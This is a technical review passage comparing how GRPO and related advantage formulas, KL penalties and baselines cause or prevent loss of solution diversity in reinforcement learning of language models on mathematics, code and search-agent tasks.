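The KL penalty preserves little variety if the starting policy had little. If two answers earn equal reward and one started a thousand times rarer than the other, it stays a thousand times rarer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) makes this its main objection to relying on KL penalties, arguing that the target distribution itself is often concentrated when the penalty is weak and rewards are equal.

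In the running example, a policy trained with a weak penalty would end up producing almost only successful rollouts, in about the same proportions as before training. One of the five successes used three searches, so the share of rollouts with three searches would fall from 40% to 20%, not to zero. This assumes that the policy can learn to produce the successful three-search rollouts without the failed ones. If it can only choose how many searches to make, and the success rate for each number is fixed, then with a weak penalty it would search once in almost every rollout.

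### Dividing rewards by frequency

To cancel the factor p_i, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the probability of its outcome, a method they call inverse probability scaling. The logits then change at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$$

This stops when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In practice, the method estimates the probability from the outcome's frequency in the group, with a floor to avoid huge weights. If ten rollouts contain A four times, B twice and the wrong answer four times, A's reward becomes 1/0.4 = 2.5 and B's becomes 1/0.2 = 5. After subtracting the new mean of 2, each A gets +0.5 and each B gets +3, so B's probability now rises relative to A's.

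The method keeps the rest of GRPO, including centring and scaling, so if it preserves any variety, those two steps do not by themselves force a policy to narrow.

The first test uses a grid in which an agent moves step by step from a corner and collects a reward where it stops. The two-dimensional version has four equally good high-reward regions. GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, while inverse probability scaling covered all four. The distance from a distribution proportional to reward was 0.028 for GRPO and 0.003 for inverse probability scaling. In four dimensions the gap was much smaller, at 0.00052 against 0.00037. This measure favours inverse probability scaling, which aims for that distribution, whereas GRPO aims for the highest reward. All methods in this test had an entropy bonus, so a bonus of a given strength does not guarantee variety.

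Another grid had two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both early on, but eventually nearly 100% of samples ended at the one with 35 paths. Sampling every path equally often would have put 83% there. With inverse probability scaling, both endpoints stayed about equally common.

The language-model test used HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid solutions. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B and measured what share of the valid solutions it produced over repeated samples.

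| Task | GRPO | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas that fit the data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The differences are large, and all runs included a KL penalty. But the comparison omits the untrained model's coverage, so the model may have lost solutions during GRPO training or may never have found them. The gain also depended on group size. On the causal task, the new method recovered 17.6% of solutions with groups of 4, up to 43.9% with groups of 16, and up to 35.3% with groups of 32.

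Reward-proportional sampling lowers average reward when outcomes are not equally good. If the outcomes were the two search strategies with their current success rates, the policy would search three times in 27% of attempts and succeed in 55% overall, compared with 67% if it always searched once. This loss disappears when the outcomes are final answers with rewards of 0 and 1, because wrong answers then have zero probability.

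### Three correct answers out of twenty

Lochab and colleagues simulated a policy that chooses among 20 tokens, three of them correct, and trained it with GRPO for 300 steps. When the probabilities of the three correct tokens started at a ratio of 4:2:1, the most common one came to dominate in all five runs. By the end, the policy was nearly always correct, but the entropy among correct tokens was only 16% of its maximum. With a milder initial imbalance, it was 32%.

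The policy also collapsed when the three tokens started out equally likely. It settled on one token in three of the five runs and on each of the others once. The central equation does not predict this, because the exact gradient preserves a tie. Random differences in the samples must have broken the tie, after which the probability of the more common token grew faster. Sampling noise and the gradient therefore both contribute to the loss of diversity, even when no answer is better than the others.

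An entropy bonus for all tokens kept the correct ones more balanced in the simulation, but it also moved probability to wrong ones. Lochab and colleagues instead gave more weight to correct rollouts that had low probability under the policy, without changing the total advantage of the correct rollouts. In the simulation, this kept the three correct tokens nearly balanced and correctness near 100%.

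The method's stated objective has a single optimum, an even spread over correct answers, but its update does not always push the policy towards it. The update redistributes GRPO's advantages, which are all zero when every rollout is correct, so it cannot restore the balance in those groups. In the example with A and B, the paper's weight of 0.2 for a language-model run would slow the drift towards A by a fifth without reversing it.

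They then trained three language models on 10,000 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty, and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, new method | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

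Pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points. Single-attempt accuracy changed little, except in the smallest model, where it fell by two points. Equations in correct solutions also became more varied. Other methods sometimes came close, such as an entropy bonus added to the advantage, which reached 83.1 on the second model. The way GRPO divides credit among successes therefore affects variety, even when the group mean and standard deviation are the same.

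d'Aliberti and colleagues provide a more direct measure. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has a checker that identifies which solution a model gave as well as whether it was correct, so they can compute the chance that two correct responses differ. They trained Qwen2.5-3B in five domains with Dr. GRPO, with GRPO and with a third objective, MaxRL. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way; after Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. Since Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, scaling is not necessary for this loss.

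Their remedy stores one example of each correct solution found and periodically replays the stored examples in training. Replaying all of them equally often preserved more solutions than replaying each in proportion to how often the model had found it, by about 0.6 per problem in a graph-colouring task. The comparison held the rest of the replay procedure fixed, so it is good evidence that weighting by frequency causes some of the narrowing. A KL penalty also preserved variety, but matching the variety achieved by replay meant losing some correctness on average.

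### Fitting a single peak

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, explain the same loss through the direction of the KL divergence. They define a target distribution p* proportional to exp(R/α), where α is the weight on entropy, and compare two ways of measuring the distance to it:

$$\text{reverse: }\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p^*(y)}\qquad\text{forward: }\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

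The reverse KL divergence averages over what the policy produces, so ignoring a peak of the target adds little to it. If the target gives A and B half each, a policy that always answers A has a reverse divergence of log 2, about 0.69. Its forward divergence is infinite because it never produces B. Maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to minimising the reverse divergence. Li and colleagues argue that GRPO corresponds to the limit α → 0, in which the target puts all its probability on the single best rollout.

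That limit is a single spike only if one rollout is strictly best. If A and B are equally good, the target stays evenly divided between them however small α is. The reverse divergence is zero only when the policy matches the whole target, so a policy flexible enough to match it minimises the divergence by keeping every peak. Reverse KL favours one peak when the policy cannot represent them all, or when training stops before the policy has found them. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* warns against equating reverse KL with seeking one peak, and finds that forward KL regularisation can also specify a concentrated target.

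The remedy in *Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a term to the GRPO loss that matches the policy's relative preferences within each group to the rewards. It raised solution quality on visual optimisation puzzles from 38.4% to 43.1% of a reference solver's, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 42.5% to 44.5%. Without the GRPO loss, the new term reached only 38.5% on the puzzles. Li and colleagues also report lower entropy with their method than with GRPO. The gains are useful, but they don't show that reverse KL caused GRPO to lose good solutions.

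### Where the probability of a failure goes

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, point to another mechanism, *probability squeezing*. If an update makes an unlikely response even less likely, most of the probability that response loses goes to the one that was already most likely.

Their proof contains a sign error. They lower one logit and conclude that nearly all other responses become less likely, but by their own formula all of them become more likely by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. A real gradient step does change these ratios because, by the theorem of Yu and colleagues, it also raises the other logits, and raises those of common responses most. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and the policy samples the rarest one, which fails. One step of size 1 with an advantage of −1 changes the probabilities to 78.3%, 21.5% and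 0.2%. The second response loses a quarter of its probability although it was not sampled.

In a centred group, the positive advantages of successes cancel this push on unsampled responses across the group as a whole, but not at every point within a response. If all the rollouts that begin with a particular sentence fail, their advantages do not cancel at the next word, and squeezing can occur there.

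Huo and colleagues alternate GRPO with short phases that train on the policy's own less likely rollouts. On five mathematics competitions, their method had a higher average pass@128 than GRPO alone in five of six combinations of model and training set. In the sixth, with a 7-billion-parameter model and 5,000 questions, the average was 48.7%, compared with 50.7% for GRPO alone.

Narrowing may not be universal, even among the GRPO runs. With 3,000 training questions, GRPO lowered average pass@128 from 40.0% to 36.7% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but raised it from 34.7% to 48.0% in the larger one. The larger model learned to solve many more problems, though it may still have lost some ways of solving them.

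### Separating the objective from the normaliser

These accounts explain well how a policy can lose one of two equally good strategies. They are much less informative about a strategy that is worse now but could improve. The central equation assumes fixed rewards, so it leaves out improvement through practice, as does the choice part of the two-part gradient. Methods that spread probability among successes also do little for such a strategy while it rarely succeeds.

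To separate the two causes, researchers could train copies of one agent with the same average-reward objective but different baselines. One arm would use the group mean, another the group mean with scaling, and a third a success rate measured beforehand from separate rollouts. The third would remove group centring without adding much noise. A second set of runs would combine each baseline with a change to the objective, such as a KL penalty or inverse probability scaling. Because normalisers change the speed of training, the researchers would have to compare variety at equal accuracy, not after equal numbers of steps.

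If the objective and its gradient cause the narrowing, the first three arms should all lose variety at about the same rate as their accuracy rises, and changing the objective should help all of them. If group centring causes it, the third arm should keep more strategies at the same accuracy. The comparison by d'Aliberti and colleagues cannot distinguish these explanations, because Dr. GRPO and GRPO both subtract the group mean. Some strategies improve with practice, so the experiment would also need a run that forces the agent to search three times and lasts long enough to measure how good it can become at this.

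## Experiments on mathematical reasoning that change only the advantage

Several studies have run parts of such an experiment on real language models. They trained copies of one model on the same questions with the same number of rollouts, and changed only the formula that turns rewards into advantages. They mostly report accuracy, pass@k and entropy rather than counting strategies.

### Giving successes more or less credit

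Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight rollouts per question. They multiplied or divided every positive advantage by 10, which upset the balance between positive and negative advantages in a GRPO group. For example, if two of eight rollouts succeed, each success normally gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Multiplying changes each success to +17.3 and dividing changes it to +0.17, while each failure stays at −0.58.

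| Model | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC 2023, pass@1 | AMC 2023, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.4 | 96.3 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 40.6 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.5 | 95.0 | 10.3 | 46.7 | 59.2 | 92.5 |
| Successes × 10 | 75.5 | 93.2 | 9.7 | 40.0 | – | – |
| Successes ÷ 10 | 77.2 | 97.0 | 10.8 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

(For the AMC, another American mathematics competition, the paper prints identical figures for GRPO and for multiplied credit at every k. This is probably a copying mistake, so the table omits them.)

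The trained models differ little in single-attempt accuracy but a lot in pass@256. Dividing the credit for successes kept pass@256 at or above the starting model's level and above GRPO's on all three tests. The largest gap, 13 points on the AIME, is only four problems, since the AIME has 30 problems a year.

Entropy fell during training with GRPO and fell fastest with multiplied credit. With divided credit, it rose almost from the start and kept rising, but in three of ten repeated runs, training collapsed late and the number of questions with no correct rollout rose sharply. Yu and colleagues then tried a gentler version that multiplies the positive advantages by the batch's mean reward, so successes get reduced credit at first and nearly full credit once the model solves most questions. None of ten runs collapsed, and pass@256 was the same as with division by 10. At a mean reward of 0.6,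 this version cuts the credit by 40%, whereas division by 10 cuts it by 90%, so the benefit does not seem to need an extreme imbalance.

With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, dividing again preserved pass@256 best, but every trained version ended up below the starting model.

All of these runs subtract the group mean, so they do not test centring. The same paper comes closer to testing it with W-REINFORCE, a 2025 method that gives each success a small fixed credit and each failure −1, without subtracting a mean. W-REINFORCE reached 56.7% on the AIME at 256 attempts, compared with 46.7% for GRPO, and 96.7% on MATH. Reducing the credit for successes therefore seems to raise pass@256 with or without centring.

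The runs also differed in the size of their updates. Multiplying the positive advantages by 10 makes the sum of a group's absolute advantages 5.5 times as large, and dividing them by 10 makes it 0.55 times as large. Larger updates could explain some of the faster fall in entropy, but smaller updates could only slow a fall and could not make entropy rise.

### Trained models that fall below their starting point

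GRPO's losses at 256 attempts match a well-known result. Yue, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning often improves a model's first attempt without extending the range of problems it can solve given very many attempts, and sometimes narrows that range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies groups in which every attempt fails as a likely reason.

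The pattern has held up for standard training, but the idea that it limits what reinforcement learning can do has not. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during training. Luck could explain part of this. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% per attempt has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and a 23% chance of being solved in another 256 without any training.

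Another experiment in the same paper avoids this weakness. Training only on questions the model had failed on all eight attempts raised overall pass@256 above the starting model's on two benchmarks. Training on questions with higher success rates could lower pass@256, and the declines grew with the success rate. Much of the loss may therefore come from continuing to train on questions the model can already solve.

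The result also varies by task and length of training. In *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), models trained to score image quality stayed ahead of their starting models even at 512 attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts Yue and colleagues with ProRL, a 2025 project whose developers argue that much longer training lets models solve some previously unreachable problems.

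### On programming problems, more blame lowered pass@100

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compared advantage formulas by the total weight they put on successes and on failures at each solve rate. If a share p of a group's rollouts succeed, one can write the update as

$$m_S(p)\,\bar\nabla_S-m_F(p)\,\bar\nabla_F$$

where the two gradient terms are the average directions that make the group's successes and failures more likely. GRPO sets both weights to √(p(1−p)), and Dr. GRPO sets both to p(1−p). One of the new rules keeps Dr. GRPO's weight on successes and divides the weight on failures by a number δ. With δ = 0.5, failures count double.

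The researchers trained two models on 25,000 competitive programming problems: a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model already fine-tuned on written reasoning, and the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model. They adjusted the learning rates so that formulas with larger advantages did not simply produce larger steps. They tested the models on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and on the AIME, which was not part of the training. GRPO in these comparisons subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

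Giving failures double weight lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@100 on all four tests, by 1.0 to 2.3 points. The drop amounts to less than one problem on each year's AIME, but about nine problems on each version of LiveCodeBench. Single-attempt accuracy rose on three of the four tests.

Decugis and colleagues found that failure-heavy training mostly changed the model's output layer, and mostly in one direction. It made tokens that do not occur in code, such as Chinese or Russian text, less likely. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the output layer accounted for around 90% of the total weight change, compared with under 10% in balanced training. When they periodically reset the last four layers towards their original values, most of the gains disappeared. The model had high entropy throughout but learned little that was specific to any problem. Across all the formulas they tried,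 entropy did not correlate with pass@100.

Several differences might explain why Yu and colleagues found the opposite. Their imbalance was tenfold rather than twofold, and their model had not first been fine-tuned on reasoning. They also sampled test answers at a temperature of 0.6, while Decugis and colleagues used 1.0. A lower temperature makes likely tokens even likelier, which reduces variety, and a high-entropy policy can lose more variety without harm.

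How the benchmarks check answers may also matter. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would solve 23% of the problems on average. A model that varies its wrong answers more can therefore raise its pass@256 without finding a valid solution. By contrast, random programs almost never pass a set of unit tests.

### Why the balance cancels out on average

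These effects are surprising, because a short calculation shows that the balance should not matter for the direction of the average update. Suppose that the advantage depends only on which rollouts in the group succeeded, as it does in all the rules above. Let s₊ and s₋ be the average gradient directions of successes and failures under the policy, and let c₊ and c₋ be the average credit and blame per rollout. The three-line baseline proof gives p s₊ + (1−p) s₋ = 0, and p s₊ is the gradient of the success rate. The average update is therefore

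$$c_+\,s_+-c_-\,s_-=\Big(\frac{c_+}{p}+\frac{c_-}{1-p}\Big)\nabla p$$

Because the bracket is positive, every such rule pushes the success rate on a single question upwards, and the rules differ only in how fast they do so. On average, none of them can favour the strategy of searching three times any more than plain REINFORCE does.

The rules differ in how much weight they give each question. Under GRPO, a question that the policy solves 10% of the time has the same average weight as one it solves 90% of the time. When Yu and colleagues divided the credit for successes by 10, the harder question's weight dropped to about a fifth of the easier one's. When they multiplied the credit instead, the harder question's weight was almost five times the easier one's. The runs with divided credit did best on the AIME even though they gave hard questions less weight.

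The calculation leaves out noise from small groups, clipping, division by answer length, and the use of each batch for several updates (four in Yu and colleagues' experiments). One or more of these must cause the rise in entropy. Noise is a plausible cause, because reducing the credit for successes is equivalent to raising the baseline. When half the rollouts succeed, advantages of +0.1 and −1 are equivalent, apart from scale, to using a baseline of 0.91. High baselines also made policies slower to commit in Chung and colleagues' bandit experiments.

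### Raising and lowering the baseline

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, too much entropy. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, which loosens the upper clipping limit to keep entropy from collapsing. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high, while accuracy stopped improving soon after step 100. Most of the entropy growth occurred in rollouts with negative advantages. Wu and colleagues concluded that the mean baseline penalised too many failures on hard questions.

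Their remedy replaces the group mean with a quantile of the group's rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, a quantile is itself either 0 or 1:

$$b=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p\le 1-K\\ 1 & \text{if } p>1-K\end{cases}$$

At the usual setting, K = 0.4, the baseline is 0 for groups in which at most 60% of rollouts succeed, so the failures get an advantage of zero and the model learns only from the successes. In groups with more successes, the baseline is 1, so the successes get an advantage of zero and the model learns only from the failures. The method still divides by the standard deviation. About 80% of rollouts have an advantage of zero.

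In the running example, five of ten rollouts succeed, so each success gets +2 and failures get no penalty. The net push on the log-odds of searching three times is −0.20 per rollout, the same as under GRPO. The three failures with that strategy no longer push its log-odds down, but the four successes with one search, which also get +2 each, still do.

To explain why the method should control entropy, Wu and colleagues use a formula for the change in entropy H after a small step of size η:

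$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi,\ \pi\,(r-b)\big)$$

This formula is valid only if the advantages average to zero. For any other baseline, the exact gradient with respect to an answer's logit is π(r − b − (p − b)) = π(r − p), so b cancels and the average first-order change in entropy is the same for every baseline. The formula implies that a higher baseline always leads to a larger increase or a smaller fall in entropy, so that a baseline of 0 would guard against an explosion on hard questions and a baseline of 1 against a collapse on easy ones, but neither guarantee holds once b cancels. Decugis and colleagues derive a similar formula with an extra term for the imbalance between successes and failures, and that term drops out for the same reason.

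The experimental results do not depend on the proof. Adding the quantile baseline to DAPO raised single-attempt accuracy from 39.7% to 48.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 32.7% to 34.9% on the 2025 AIME, while pass@16 rose by about one point or less. Wu and colleagues also added it to three other training methods, one of them with a 30-billion-parameter model. Single-attempt accuracy on the AIME rose in five of six comparisons, by up to 4.4 points, and pass@16 rose in all six, by 1.4 to 5.8 points.

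Both too much and too little entropy limited the gains in accuracy. With K = 0.8, the baseline was 1 for most groups, entropy and answer length rose, and accuracy levelled off early. With K = 0.2, training was stable, but entropy stayed low and accuracy improved little.

A further test suggests that clipping is part of the explanation. Ignoring only the failures on hard questions gave nearly the full benefit with DAPO's loose upper clipping limit of 0.28, but ignoring only the successes on easy questions worked better with a limit of 0.20, which lets entropy collapse more easily. This also helps reconcile the method with the results of Yu and colleagues. Entropy was falling in their GRPO runs, so extra weight on failures helped, whereas the DAPO runs already had more entropy than was useful.

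Decugis and colleagues tested a smoother rule of the same kind, in which a success gets an advantage of (1−p)² and a failure gets −p². In both models, single-attempt accuracy was higher than with GRPO on every test where they compared the two methods. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it rose from 58.4% to 70.3% on the 2024 AIME. Pass@100 rose in some comparisons and fell in others.

They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE, without subtracting a group mean, which is the most direct test of centring in these studies. On the larger version of LiveCodeBench, pass@100 was 71.2% before reinforcement learning, 69.8% after REINFORCE and 80.6% after training with the group mean subtracted. Single-attempt accuracy was 40.7% with REINFORCE and 52.6% with the mean subtracted. The paper's list of formulas suggests that failures may have earned −1 instead of 0 in the REINFORCE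 run, which would amount to a fixed baseline of one half. In this experiment, subtracting the group mean preserved more variety than using a baseline that ignores the question. Both rules have the same average direction on each question, so the most likely reason is that subtracting the mean reduces noise.

### Changing how much each question counts

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weights of whole questions, which one can defend as an adaptive step size. In Yu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, leaving it out made little difference with one attempt or with 256. GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, were within one point of each other in single-attempt accuracy on all three tests. At 256 attempts they tied on MATH and the AIME, and Dr. GRPO solved one more of the 40 AMC problems. With 16 attempts the gap on the AMC was wider, at 87.8% against 80.6%. Dr. GRPO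 also drops the division by answer length, so this difference may not be due to dividing by the standard deviation.

Stronger changes to the weights had clearer effects. Yu and colleagues divided each advantage by √p, which favours hard questions, or by √(1−p), which favours easy ones. Favouring hard questions raised pass@256 over GRPO on all three tests, and on the AMC it rose from 92.5% to 100%. Favouring easy questions left pass@256 unchanged on MATH and the AIME and raised it to 95% on the AMC. Decugis and colleagues multiplied Dr. GRPO's advantages by (1−p), which also favours hard questions. This improved the 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy and pass@100 on programming problems, but its pass@100 on the AIME fell by about 3.5 points. The larger model gained almost nothing on programming, and its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 41.2%, compared with 58.4%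 for GRPO.

They explain the mixed results as a trade-off. The model may learn more from each success on a hard question, but successes are rare, so the estimates are noisier and fewer questions contribute. They calculate that a rule that strongly favours hard questions helps only if those questions carry at least about twice the signal of an average one.

In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) compared "group-mean" and "leave-one-out" baselines, which also differ in how they weight questions. They trained models to get at least one of five attempts right on 4×4 Sudoku and "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver must work out who is lying. Both rules give credit to at most one attempt per group and never penalise a failure. Under the leave-one-out rule, a success gets +1 if it is the only one in the group, and otherwise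 no attempt gets anything. Under the group-mean rule, one randomly chosen success gets 1 minus the group mean, so if three of five attempts succeed, the chosen one gets +0.4.

| Pass@5, average of three runs | Leave-one-out | Group mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, one policy | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Sudoku, five policies | 75.9 | 80.3 |
| Knights and knaves, one policy | 86.5 | 90.6 |
| Knights and knaves, five policies | 88.5 | 93.2 |

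The rows with five policies use five jointly trained sets of added weights, each of which supplies one attempt. The paper calls these "stratified policies", but the method is unrelated to Stratified GRPO. The group-mean rule did best in every row, although the gap in the first row is within the variation between runs.

The leave-one-out rule is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of pass@5, and the group-mean rule is not. For one policy, the formula above gives the average weight of a question under each:

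$$\text{leave-one-out: } 5(1-p)^4\qquad\text{group mean: } (1-p)+(1-p)^2+(1-p)^3+(1-p)^4$$

The two are close at a success rate of 20%, at 2.0 and 2.4, but they are 0.31 and 0.94 at 50%, and 0.008 and 0.25 at 80%. Leave-one-out nearly ignores questions that the model usually solves, and many groups therefore produce no update. This result does not apply to the ordinary leave-one-out baseline, which differs from group centring only by a constant factor.

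The next table sorts the main comparisons by what the researchers changed. Each cell gives the score before and after the change.

| Change to the advantage | Study and test | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: group mean added | Decugis and colleagues, LiveCodeBench v6 | 29.4 → 37.4 | 55.8 → 62.5 (k = 100) |
| Baseline: mean replaced by quantile | Wu and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 39.7 → 48.2 | 71.2 → 71.6 (k = 16) |
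| Balance: successes ÷ 10 | Yu and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 10.3 → 10.8 | 46.7 → 60.0 (k = 256) |
| Balance: failures × 2 | Decugis and colleagues, LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 → 35.7 | 62.5 → 60.5 (k = 100) |
| Scaling: no division by standard deviation | Yu and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 10.3 → 11.0 | 46.7 → 46.7 (k = 256) |
| Scaling: hard questions favoured | Yu and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 10.3 → 11.8 | 46.7 → 50.3 (k = 256) |
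| Scaling: hard questions favoured | Decugis and colleagues, LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 → 40.3 | 62.5 → 66.0 (k = 100) |

Changing the balance had opposite effects in the two studies that tested it. Favouring hard questions helped smaller models in both studies. In the one comparison that added a group mean, both measures improved.

### Two schedules in opposite directions

Both Yu and colleagues and Decugis and colleagues concluded that no fixed rule suits the whole of training, but their schedules run in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues favour easy questions first and hard ones later. They reduce the credit for successes early on and restore it as the model improves. FADE, the method of Decugis and colleagues, favours hard questions first and then moves towards medium ones. It begins with balanced credit and puts more weight on failures once entropy drops below a target.

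Each schedule beat GRPO in its own setting. The first raised single-attempt accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 10.3% to 11.3% and pass@256 from 46.7% to 56.7%. The adjustment for successes alone gave a higher pass@256, 60.0%, so adding the schedule for difficulty did not improve pass@256. FADE raised pass@100 on the newer LiveCodeBench from 62.5% to 68.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 83.7% to 85.3% for the larger one. Neither paper tested the reverse order in its ablations, so these results don't show which order is better. The best order may depend on how much entropy and skill the model starts with, as seems to be the case for the quantile baseline.

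### From single answers to agents

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and some effects were smaller in larger models. When Decugis and colleagues trained two models with extra penalties for failures, the dominant direction made up 46% of the change in the larger model's output layer, compared with 78–96% in the smaller model's.

All the rewards were also binary, and the result that every rule has the same average direction depends on this. If a checker gives partial credit, a rule that multiplies only the advantages above the mean changes what the policy maximises. The policy could then favour a strategy with occasional excellent results over one that is reliably good.

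Decugis and colleagues trained only on single-turn tasks, but they extend their formula to multi-turn agents by multiplying the weights at each turn by the probability of reaching it. Even with binary rewards, a group whose advantages balance overall may not balance at each turn. In the running example, GRPO's ten advantages add up to zero, but only the four rollouts that searched three times contribute to the tokens written after the second search. Their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and −1, so ordinary GRPO is already a failure-heavy rule at that point in the task.

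## Experiments on agents that search

Researchers can count a search agent's strategies directly, because each rollout contains a definite number of searches. Zhu and colleagues tested their case against the shared average on such agents. They trained the base and instruction-tuned ("instruct") versions of Qwen2.5-3B to answer factual questions from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, using a retriever that returned three passages per query. Each rollout could last up to four turns and received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference exactly, and 0 otherwise.

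The experiments compared GRPO with purely stratified advantages, which are computed only among rollouts with the same number of searches, and with the proposed blend of the two. Training lasted 200 steps, with eight rollouts per question. Each batch was used for only one update, so clipping can have had little effect here, though it may explain some of the entropy changes in the mathematical experiments.

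### Gains on questions that need several facts

The training questions came from Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough ("single-hop"), and HotpotQA, where the agent has to combine facts ("multi-hop"). Zhu and colleagues tested the agents on these two sets and five others. Averaging their scores by type of question gives:

| Model and method | All seven | Three single-hop sets | Four multi-hop sets |
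|---|---|---|---|
| Base, GRPO | 33.3 | 50.1 | 20.8 |
| Base, purely stratified | 36.7 | 48.0 | 28.2 |
| Base, blend | 41.6 | 50.1 | 35.3 |
| Instruct, GRPO | 29.2 | 41.0 | 20.3 |
| Instruct, purely stratified | 39.9 | 48.9 | 33.2 |
| Instruct, blend | 40.5 | 49.9 | 33.5 |

In the base model, the blend's whole gain is on multi-hop questions, where a second or third search should help most. The model stayed at about one search per question under GRPO but settled at about 2.5 under the blend.

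Just over half of the base model's overall gain comes from Bamboogle, a multi-hop set of only 125 questions, where accuracy rose from 12.9% with GRPO to 42.7% with the blend. The GRPO score is remarkably low, since *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), whose set-up Zhu and colleagues followed, reports 22.4% for the same model trained without any search engine. The blend still raises the average on the other multi-hop sets from 23.4% to 32.8%.

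An average of 2.5 searches suggests that the agent also searches repeatedly when one search would be enough. If half the training questions were single-hop and the agent searched once for each, it would have to search four times for each of the others, the most the turn limit could allow. The extra searches made no difference to the base model's single-hop accuracy. This is consistent with a method that weakens the pressure to choose between strategies, though Zhu and colleagues do not report search counts by question type.

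### How much of the gap is exploration

The largest gain over GRPO, 11.3 points, is for the instruct model, whose GRPO run collapsed during training. Zhu and colleagues also attribute this collapse to the shared average, but a collapsed run scores badly whatever the cause, so the gap reflects both training instability and differences in exploration. Jin and colleagues reached 33.6% with GRPO on the same instruct model, training questions and retriever. The blend's gain over that run is 6.9 points. Zhu and colleagues took most of their other baseline scores from Jin and colleagues, but not the GRPO scores.

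Zhu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, but other studies give a rough idea of how much GRPO results vary. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, rebuilt the *Search-R1* system to compare training methods. Across the three studies, five GRPO runs with 3-billion-parameter models average between 19.1% and 24.9% on multi-hop questions, while the four stratified runs, pure or blended, average between 28.2% and 35.3%. This large improvement is therefore probably real. The best stratified agent nearly matches the 35.5% that Xu and colleagues obtained with GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter model.

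Comparisons between studies are still risky, because details such as the prompt can matter as much as the advantage formula. Jin and colleagues' GRPO run with the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 27.7% on the multi-hop sets, almost eight points below Xu and colleagues' run, which used a prompt that asked for searches and answers without written reasoning in between.

Also, 200 steps is a short run. In the earlier model of choice and skill, a strategy can lose most of its share before it recovers, so GRPO's plateau at one search could be permanent or could be the low point before a recovery.

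### The same experiment without a group average

If subtracting the group average limits agents to one search, training without this step should let them search more. Xu and colleagues ran something close to this test, comparing GRPO with REINFORCE, which they describe as using the reward directly, without a baseline. They kept the prompt, the exact-match reward and the other settings the same.

With every method tested, the 3-billion-parameter model ended up searching once per question on every benchmark. The REINFORCE agent averaged 20.2% on the multi-hop sets and the GRPO agent 20.0%. REINFORCE does not use group centring, so an agent can settle on one search without it, as expected from the two-part gradient.

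Xu and colleagues blame the small model's limited ability to handle several rounds of search. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because in the stratified results a model of the same size made about 2.5 searches and answered far more multi-hop questions correctly. It seems the model could learn to use several searches, but training for average reward led it away from them before it had learned to.

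The 7-billion-parameter agents did not get stuck at one search.

| Method, 7-billion-parameter model | Single-hop accuracy | Searches | Multi-hop accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 52.0 | 1.02 | 35.4 | 1.68 |
| GRPO | 51.2 | 1.03 | 35.5 | 1.84 |

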